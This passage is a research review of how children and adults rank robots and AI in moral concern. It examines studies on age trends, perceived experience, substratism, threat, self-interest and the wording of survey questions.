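In their fourth experiment, Reinecke and colleagues tested whether children would give up something of their own. The 151 children, aged 5 to 10, received four tokens at a time and could share them with each of four recipients: the boy, the robot, the bear and a rock. Any tokens they kept went towards a prize.

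The researchers had expected the boy to receive the most, followed by the robot and then the bear and the rock. The boy and the robot each received significantly more than the rock, but no other differences were statistically significant, including those between the robot and the boy or the bear. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less than younger ones to the robot, the bear and especially the rock, though the trends for the robot and the bear were barely significant.

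Some children gave tokens to the rock, which is hard to explain as moral concern. They may have been playing along with the game or trying to look generous, since they made every choice in front of an experimenter. Like the rock, a robot has no obvious use for a token. The result is reasonable evidence that children distinguish robots from rocks, but weak evidence of how close they place robots to people.

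### Whether moral concern narrows with age

The decline in concern for robots fits a broader argument by Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, that children's moral concern narrows with age in some areas. By contrast, many philosophers and psychologists have assumed that children start by caring about those close to them and learn to care about others as their reasoning improves. Marshall and colleagues define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect, and they rely on children's judgments of what is right rather than on their behavior.

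In the United States and Germany, younger children said that parents, friends and strangers all had a duty to help a child who had fallen or was hungry, while older children thought that only parents did. In another American study, younger children were more likely than older children and adults to think a bystander had to help someone in need, whether that person was near or far away.

Children and adults differ most strikingly over animals. When Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to choose between human and animal lives, children aged 5 to 9 tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person. Adults saved one person over even 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Later researchers found the same difference in Poland and Spain. In their review *How Do Children Value Animals?* (2022), Neldner and Wilks conclude that young children give animals a high moral standing, which falls from late childhood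 into adulthood. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues, in their review *The development of humans' moral views of other animals* (2026), also describe children's views as more inclusive than those of adults.

Marshall and colleagues also cite evidence against a general narrowing. As children get older, they give more of their own stickers to strangers, give up more to correct inequalities that affect others, and become more willing to share equally with outgroups. Age trends also differ across cultures. Older children in India and Japan generally still said that friends and strangers must help, and in Uganda older children were more likely to say so than younger ones. Marshall and colleagues consider the research on behaviour too mixed for firm conclusions.

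They count the circle study as support because its youngest children put more animals at the centre than its oldest did. But the older children also excluded fewer entities. Overall, the order of entities in children's circles seems to change more with age than the size of the circles. Humans move inward, some animals move outward, and trees rank higher.

None of this evidence is about machines. Marshall and colleagues name artificial intelligence, plants and criminals as subjects for future research, the same entities whose ranking by adults is uncertain. Robots may also lose moral standing for a different reason than animals do. An adult who saves one person over 100 dogs may still believe that dogs can feel, but most of the adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study denied that the robot could. Older children may be just as willing as younger ones to protect anything that suffers, but less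 likely to believe that a robot suffers.

### Cartoon robots and missing villains

Children's answers about Drew may not extend to other machines. He was a cartoon figure with a human name and a humanoid body, and the stories called him "he". These features, which a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner lacks, encourage children to treat him as a person. The participants were also all from the United States and Canada.

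Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, had 120 children and teenagers interact with a real, commercial humanoid robot and then watch a person harm it. Those aged 8 and 9 were more likely than those aged 14 and 15 to judge that hitting a robot or a virtual character is wrong, so the decline with age is not limited to studies that used cartoons.

Reinecke and colleagues included no plants, living animals or reviled humans, so they didn't test whether children rank a robot above a tree or a murderer. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, come closest to including reviled humans. They showed 38 Chinese children aged 5 and 6 a vehicle heading towards one or more characters, and asked whether to divert it towards others. Some of the characters had behaved well and others badly, for instance by throwing things to injure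 people.

Behaviour mattered far more than whether the characters were human. The children almost always saved well-behaved characters, and rated doing so as equally appropriate for humans and robots. For badly behaved characters, they rated saving humans as slightly more appropriate than saving robots. When everyone involved had behaved badly, the average ratings were 2.78 for humans and 2.28 for robots on a scale from 1 to 7. Each scenario contained only humans or only robots, so the children never had to choose between a bad person and a harmless robot. Testing whether the adult finding about murderers holds for children would require that choice.

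The differences between children and adults may also reflect generation. The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' second experiment were 34 on average and grew up without voice assistants, while many of the children have probably talked to one at home. Children who think that robots can be hurt might still think so as adults. Among the adults in Pauketat and Anthis's survey, younger generations were also less inclined to exclude AI.

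Two findings suggest that generation is not the whole explanation. The third experiment found a trend among children born only about five years apart, who grew up with much the same technology. Earlier groups of children also showed the decline, including Shen's participants. Reinecke and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, in which 15-year-olds were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to see a mistreated robot as having a mind and moral standing. If generation alone were responsible, teenagers in 2012 and 2015 should have differed little from children born a few years after them.

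Age and generation could still both affect the ratings, because people may grow less generous towards robots as they get older while each generation starts out more generous than the last. Separating the two effects would require asking the same people again. The children from Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment are probably mostly teenagers by now, and asking them about Drew again would show whether they have come to rate a robot like a toy.

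## Correlational studies and experiments on why machines rank low

Moral concern depends on more than whether people think something can feel. In the 2025 rating study, participants credited the robot puppy Jennie with slightly more capacity to feel than a river, yet they gave the river far more moral concern. In the circle tasks, people likewise placed robots and AI further out than an apple tree.

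Four explanations are specific enough to test. People may think that machines feel nothing. They may care less about things that aren't alive or natural. They may be prejudiced against some minds because those minds aren't made of biological material (substratism). Or they may see machines as a threat. Ladak and colleagues' summary of their ratings already rules out the simplest versions of the first two. The "alive" and "natural" columns were added for this report.

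| Kind of entity | Perceived experience | Alive | Natural | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Moderate to very high | Yes | Yes | High to very high |
| River | Very low | No | Yes | High |
| Corporation | Low | No | No | Moderate |
| Machines | Very low to low | No | No | Low |
| Rock | Very low | No | Yes | Very low |

None of the three middle columns matches the order in which these entities rank. The river and the rock are alike in all three, yet the river ranks near the animals and the rock comes last. Each explanation could still account for part of the gap between machines and the entities ranked above them.

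### Perceived experience

Ladak and colleagues used regression to estimate how participants' moral concern for a machine varied with the mind they saw in it. Across 6,895 ratings of the 14 machines, an extra 10 points of perceived experience (what people think a machine can feel) went with 4.3 more points of moral patiency. An extra 10 points of perceived agency (what they think it can plan and do) went with only 2.0 more.

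Perceived experience and agency together explained only 18 percent of the variation in moral patiency. Jennie averaged 12 points higher than the Roomba vacuum cleaner on perceived experience. In the regression, that difference corresponds to a gap of about 5 points in moral patiency, but the actual gap was 17.5 points. Perceived agency can't explain the rest, because participants rated Jennie lowest in agency of all the machines.

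A second regression covered all 26 entities and allowed machines to follow a different line from everything else.

| Predicted moral patiency | Machines | Other entities |
|---|---|---|
| With no perceived mind at all | 14.8 | 32.5 |
| Added by 10 points of perceived experience | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Added by 10 points of perceived agency | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The link between perceived experience and moral concern was stronger for machines than for other entities. Ladak and colleagues infer that experience, which people think machines lack, may be particularly important to machines' moral standing. But the machines were all rated low on experience. If an increase in perceived experience raises concern more at the low end of the scale, whatever the entity, a single curved relationship could produce both the steeper slope for machines and the shallower one for other entities.

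The 17.7-point gap in the first row depends on which entities machines are compared with, so it isn't purely a penalty for being a machine. The 32.5 for other entities is an average over things as different as the rock and the river. A machine with no perceived mind would still score slightly above the rock, which averaged 11.74. The gap reflects the inclusion of the river and the corporation at least as much as any prejudice against machines, and it would be smaller if the list had more entities like the rock and fewer like the river.

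The same regression gives a rough estimate of how much more feeling people would have to see in a machine for it to rank as high as the ant, the lowest-ranked animal. A machine with as much perceived agency as Cicero, the game player that scored highest on agency, would need a perceived experience score between 43 and 76. Jennie, the machine with the highest experience score, had 17. This estimate assumes that seeing more feeling in a machine causes people to care more about it, but being fond of a machine could also lead people to credit it with feelings.

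Experiments can separate the two directions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about a hypothetical office assistant named Corion. Some participants read that Corion had moods and emotions and enjoyed a cool breeze, while others read that it had no feelings or senses. The descriptions worked, since the first group rated Corion's sentience at 69 out of 100 on average and the second group rated it at 6.

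Moral consideration changed much less. In the experiment that varied only sentience, participants who read about the sentient Corion agreed more that considerations of fairness apply to AI, but only by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They also agreed slightly more with statements about treating AI well, but this difference just missed statistical significance. Both effects were significant but still small in the two larger experiments that followed.

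The effect was modest partly because the moral questions were about robots and AI in general. A participant could believe that Corion feels pleasure and want it treated kindly without changing their mind about other robots, such as vacuum cleaners. The experiments probably understate how much concern people would show for Corion itself.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that only feeling matters. Reading that Corion could set its own goals and turn itself on also raised participants' moral consideration of AI, by about 0.6 points for treatment and 0.5 for fairness in the first experiment. Descriptions of autonomy made Corion seem more sentient too, so part of this effect may come from perceived feeling. In the largest experiment, participants gave AI the least moral consideration after reading about an assistant with neither autonomy nor feeling, and having both added little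 to having one.

None of the questions about Corion mentioned an animal, a plant or a human. AI in general rose relative to AI without these capacities, but it is unclear whether it then ranked above anything else.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Nijssen and colleagues gave participants dilemmas in which they decided whether to sacrifice one individual, in some cases a robot, to save a group of people. According to Radboud University's news release *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), participants found the choice harder the more human the robot seemed. When the researchers presented the robot as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions, participants were less likely to sacrifice it for anonymous people.

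This is stronger evidence than a rating, because sparing the robot means that people die. Participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot with feelings than an ordinary one, but this doesn't establish that some of them ranked a robot above people. If 95 percent sacrificed the ordinary robot and 85 percent sacrificed the one with feelings (invented figures), most would still put people first in both cases.

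A participant who spares the robot doesn't necessarily value it more than the people who die. Many people refuse to kill one person to save five because they think it wrong to kill someone as a means of saving others, not because they think the one is worth more. A participant who applies that rule to a robot is treating it somewhat like a person, but that doesn't mean they rank robots above humans. The experiments show that people rank a robot with feelings above one without, and perhaps that a minority give it a protection they usually reserve for humans.

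According to *A ‘sweet’ robot?* from the Dutch news site IO+, Nijssen found that adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that the same appearance made them distrustful when the robot had to save their own lives.

### Not being alive or natural

People might still rank a machine low even if it seemed to have everything else a human has. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to imaginary robots that nobody could tell from humans. In their initial interviews, most people preferred humans even after the researchers assured them that the robots would be indistinguishable in every way. Many eventually gave biology as the reason, saying that being a living organism has value in itself.

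In one of the experiments that followed, 201 people saw a picture of a woman working in a health shop. Half read that she was human, and half read that she was an advanced robot that could pass for human in long conversations.

| Average rating (0 to 10) | Described as human | Described as robot |
|---|---|---|
| Living organism and biological being | 7.62 | 0.95 |
| Consciousness, soul, empathy and sense of meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
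| Willingness to be served by her | 6.83 | 5.27 |

The picture was the same, so the label alone caused the difference. De Freitas and colleagues then tested a chain of causes in which people see the robot as non-biological, conclude that it lacks consciousness and a soul, and therefore like it less. The chain accounted for about 1.1 points of the 1.6-point difference in the last row, though the plausible range ran from almost none of the difference to more than all of it.

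If the chain is right, the first two explanations are partly the same: people may care less about machines because they think machines can't feel, and they think this because machines aren't alive. But the researchers varied whether the woman was human or a robot, which changes many beliefs at once. They also took the order of the steps from their theory. Participants might equally have decided that the robot had no inner life and then, when asked, described it as less of a living organism.

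The last row is also about shopping, and a customer can prefer a human assistant while thinking it would be just as wrong to hurt the robot. On rank, the experiment shows that a robot remains below a human in comfort and perceived mind even when the two look and act alike, but it included no animals or plants.

The most likely reason the river outranks machines and the rock is that people and animals depend on it. Being alive can't be the reason, because a river isn't alive, and being natural isn't enough, because the rock is natural and came last. Dependence would also help explain why the corporation outranks machines, since many people's livelihoods depend on companies, and why a coral reef does well in moral circle tasks.

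If people feel more moral concern for things they depend on, they should feel more for a hospital ventilator than for a robot puppy, even though they perceive less mind in the ventilator. Researchers could test this by adding a ventilator to the list of entities that participants rate. A high score would suggest that part of the gap between rivers and machines is unrelated to what machines are made of.

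### Substratism

Pauketat and Anthis define substratism, a term modeled on racism and speciesism, as prejudice against AI for its non-biological composition. In the 2022 survey that also contained the circle task, they measured it with six statements, including one that artificial beings always count for less morally than humans. They tested how well substratism and many other traits and attitudes predicted moral consideration.

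The figures below are standardised coefficients. Each is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The first outcome is exclusion, so a positive number there means less concern for AI as the predictor rises.

| Predictor | Excluding AI from considerations of fairness | Mind expected in future AI | Total on the 12-entity MES |
|---|---|---|---|
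| Substratism | .48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism | −.38 | .28 | .02 |
| Science fiction fandom | −.36 | .30 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −.29 | .19 | .08 |
| Global citizenship | −.16 | .16 | .23 |
| Realistic threat | .06 | −.10 | .02 |
| Identity threat | .01 | .13 | .07 |

Techno-animism is the belief that technology can have a spirit or life force, and global citizenship is a sense of belonging to and responsibility for the whole world. The first four predictors all had clear effects on exclusion. People high in substratism excluded AI more, while science fiction fans, techno-animists and people with warm feelings towards AI excluded it less. The full model, which included demographics, explained 70 percent of the variation in exclusion.

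The predictors together explained only 17 percent of the variation in MES totals. Substratism had a weak effect on the total that disappeared after correcting for the number of tests, and the other three main predictors had no reliable effect. This is to be expected, because ten of the twelve entities were people, animals, a tree and a reef, so robots and AI could contribute at most 6 of the 36 points. Science fiction fans, for example, may well place robots closer to the center of their moral circle than other people do, but they have no obvious reason to do the same for refugees. Global citizenship, which is about people in general, predicted the total best.

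The MES column therefore can't show why machines rank low, even though the MES comes from the task in which they ranked low. A regression on the robot and AI placements alone would be more useful, ideally after subtracting each person's placement of the apple tree. The exclusion column is about AI alone, so it explains why some people care more about AI than others do, but not why people on average put AI below trees.

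The sizes of the coefficients aren't fully comparable either. Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in stages, and each coefficient comes from the stage when its predictor was first included. The coefficient for science fiction fandom isn't adjusted for techno-animism, substratism or emotions, because these were added later. The one for positive emotions is adjusted for all the other predictors, so it may be more impressive than its size suggests.

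Substratism has the largest coefficient, but the result is partly circular. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans has almost said that fairness applies less to them. The statement also doesn't mention what the beings are made of. A person could agree because they think silicon is inferior, or because they think no machine will ever feel anything. Only the first reason is prejudice as Pauketat and Anthis define it.

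Substratism seems to be more than a general preference for hierarchy, since it correlated only weakly (.16) with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to dominate others. Earlier researchers found that this orientation correlates more strongly with speciesism, the view that animals count for less because of their species. However, few people in this left-leaning sample favoured hierarchy, which could have hidden a stronger link with substratism.

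De Freitas and colleagues came closer to a test of prejudice by measuring it two days before the main experiment. They adapted a scale of speciesism against animals, replacing "animals" with "robots", and 610 people completed both parts. In the main experiment, participants rated how comfortable they would be with the human or the robot serving them, and whether they would visit and recommend the shop. The 65 percent with higher speciesism scores rated the perfectly humanlike robot 1.3 points out of 10 lower than the human, while the other 35 percent rated the two about the same.

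That is the only result in these experiments where a robot matched a human, and it concerns customer service. The scale also included a statement that robots indistinguishable from humans should have basic legal rights. People may have rejected that statement because they doubted that such robots could have minds, so the study doesn't fully separate prejudice from beliefs about robot minds.

De Freitas and colleagues had a third group rate a "human" and then revealed that she was a robot. Even people with low scores then lowered their ratings, possibly just because they resented being deceived.

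Substratism could help explain why an apple tree outranks a robot, because a tree is biological. It can't explain why a river or a corporation does, since neither is made of living material. A cleaner test would describe two beings with identical feelings, one grown from cells and the other built from chips, and ask how wrong it would be to hurt each. Researchers would also have to check that participants believed the being built from chips had those feelings.

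### Threat and self-interest

The evidence is weak that people exclude machines from the moral circle because they feel threatened by them. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, neither realistic threat (to jobs, resources or safety), identity threat (to human uniqueness) nor negative emotions such as fear and disgust predicted exclusion. The identity threat questions correlated poorly with one another, so the survey could have missed a real effect of identity threat, but this problem doesn't apply to the other measures.

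In two sets of experiments, perceived threat even rose with acceptance. Descriptions of an autonomous Corion made participants see AI as more harmful and also give it more moral consideration. In another study by De Freitas and colleagues, 200 people watched a professor argue that robots either could or couldn't have conscious minds.

| Average rating (0 to 10) | Watched "no mind" video | Watched "mind" video |
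|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Interest in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Comfort in a shop staffed by robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Threat to what makes humans distinct | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threat to jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |

People who heard the case for robot minds found robots more threatening to human distinctiveness but also liked them more. If threat were the main reason people exclude machines from the moral circle, they should have liked robots less. However, comfort with robots differs from moral concern for them, and a robot that people would like as a companion could still rank below a hamster.

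Threat may still matter for which machines people favour. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) asked 1,163 Americans to choose, 13 times, which of two described AIs it would be more wrong to harm. All 11 features that the study varied affected people's choices. Acting on moral judgments "to a great extent" rather than not at all raised an AI's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points, and expressing emotions raised it by 22. Recognising emotions and cooperating with humans each raised it by 18 points, and having a human-like body rather than no body raised it by 16. The researchers suggest that people see AI as threatening and so reserve concern for AIs with good intentions, though they didn't measure threat. Because every choice was between two AIs, the results don't show whether any feature would raise an AI above an animal,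 a plant or a human.

Convenience is a less obvious motive than fear. The Medical Xpress article *How we decide who and what we care about*, by a moral circle researcher, gives the example of animal lovers, who are likely to deny that animals have moral standing when they are about to eat a steak. People also tend to remove an entity from their moral circle when its needs conflict with their own.

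De Freitas and colleagues found something similar for robots. In their last experiment, 519 people read about robots indistinguishable from humans in body and mind. One group also read that these robots work in radioactive mines, where the damage kills them, and another group read that they wear out and die naturally.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | No further details | Wear out naturally | Die from work in mines |
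|---|---|---|---|
| Able to understand harm to itself | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |

Participants showed about 16 points less concern for the robots in the mines than for those in the first group. The researchers think that people deny the robots' minds to feel better about exploiting them. But in their analysis, the lower rating for understanding harm accounts for only about 4 of the 16 points, so most of the drop must have another cause. Participants may have taken the mining job as a sign that society regards these robots as equipment. They may also have reasoned that if a robot doesn't go into the mine, a human will, and answered the questions about harming and exploiting robots with that in mind.

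In the first column of that table, even a robot that matches a human "both physically and mentally" scored only at the middle of the scale. In the rating study, an adult human scored 95 on moral patiency. These scores can't be compared directly, because the two studies used different questions and the mining experiment included no human, animal or plant for comparison. But if the two scales are even roughly alike, people still give a machine that perfectly resembles a human much lower moral standing than a human.

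Self-interest could also help explain why landscapes outrank machines. People build machines to do work for them, and full moral concern for a machine would restrict how they could use it. Most people who admire a coral reef give up nothing by caring about it. If so, fishermen or loggers might rank reefs and forests closer to machines than other people do.

### Why blame may explain villains but not machines

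The murderer ranks at the bottom with machines, but probably because people blame him for what he did. If so, his capacity for choice lowers his rank, since people would not blame him if he could not choose.

In the rating study, greater perceived agency was associated with more moral patiency, whereas if people treated machines in the same way, those that seem more capable of choice and responsibility should receive less concern. The self-driving car, which participants held more responsible for harm than any other machine, was among the four they most wanted to protect. In Corion's story, a boss blamed it for a mistake, but participants who read that Corion was autonomous still gave AI more moral consideration than those who read that it wasn't.

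These results concern machines that could do wrong or had made an error at work, and none had deliberately killed anyone. A robot that chose to murder might well drop in rank for the same reason as a human murderer, and might even rank below him, because it would lack both innocence and a human body. The large effect of moral judgment in the choices between AIs suggests that people care how a machine behaves, as does the finding that Chinese five- and six-year-olds saved well-behaved robots about as readily as well-behaved humans.

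The two explanations predict different responses to new information. Evidence that a machine can suffer should move it closer to the centre of the moral circle, but evidence that a murderer can suffer should change little, because people already believe he can. Learning that a brain tumour caused his violence should move him closer by removing the blame. If these predictions hold, convincing new information about either one could change the order in which people rank machines and murderers.

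### Asking whom to include or whom to exclude

An entity's apparent moral standing depends partly on how researchers word the question. Laham found that people draw larger moral circles when asked which entities to exclude than when asked which to include. People asked whom to exclude also later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment, and the size of their moral circles statistically accounted for these higher ratings.

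A plausible reason is that people mark an entity only when they are fairly sure about it. If they are in doubt, they leave it unmarked, so it counts as outside the circle when they are asked whom to include and inside when they are asked whom to exclude. The instruction would then make little difference for a close friend, about whom people have no doubt, but a large difference for entities near the boundary.

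Machines may be the clearest case, since many people have never thought about the moral standing of a robot. Murderers rank just as low, but people tend to have firm opinions about them. Suppose that 100 people held these views, which are invented:

| Invented views | Surely inside | Unsure | Surely outside | Inside when asked whom to include | Inside when asked whom to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
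| Robot | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Murderer | 25 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 35 |

The murderer ranks above the robot under one instruction and far below it under the other, even though people's opinions of both stay the same. Laham's finding is about the size of the whole moral circle, and no study seems to have compared the two instructions for machines. Medical Xpress lists this among the open questions about whether robots will gain moral standing.

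Most surveys of machines' moral standing ask about inclusion, which should produce smaller moral circles than asking about exclusion. The national AIMS surveys, for example, asked whether sentient AI deserves "to be included". A high score on Pauketat and Anthis's measure of exclusion means only that a respondent declined to include AI, not necessarily that they wanted to shut it out.

The MES avoids the problem to some extent because respondents must place every entity, so they can exclude one only by choosing "outside the moral boundary." But a respondent who has no idea what they owe a robot can put it on the fringes, alongside entities that others placed there after some thought. Asking respondents how sure they are of each placement would show whether they give a robot on the fringes the same standing as an apple tree or just haven't made up their minds about it.
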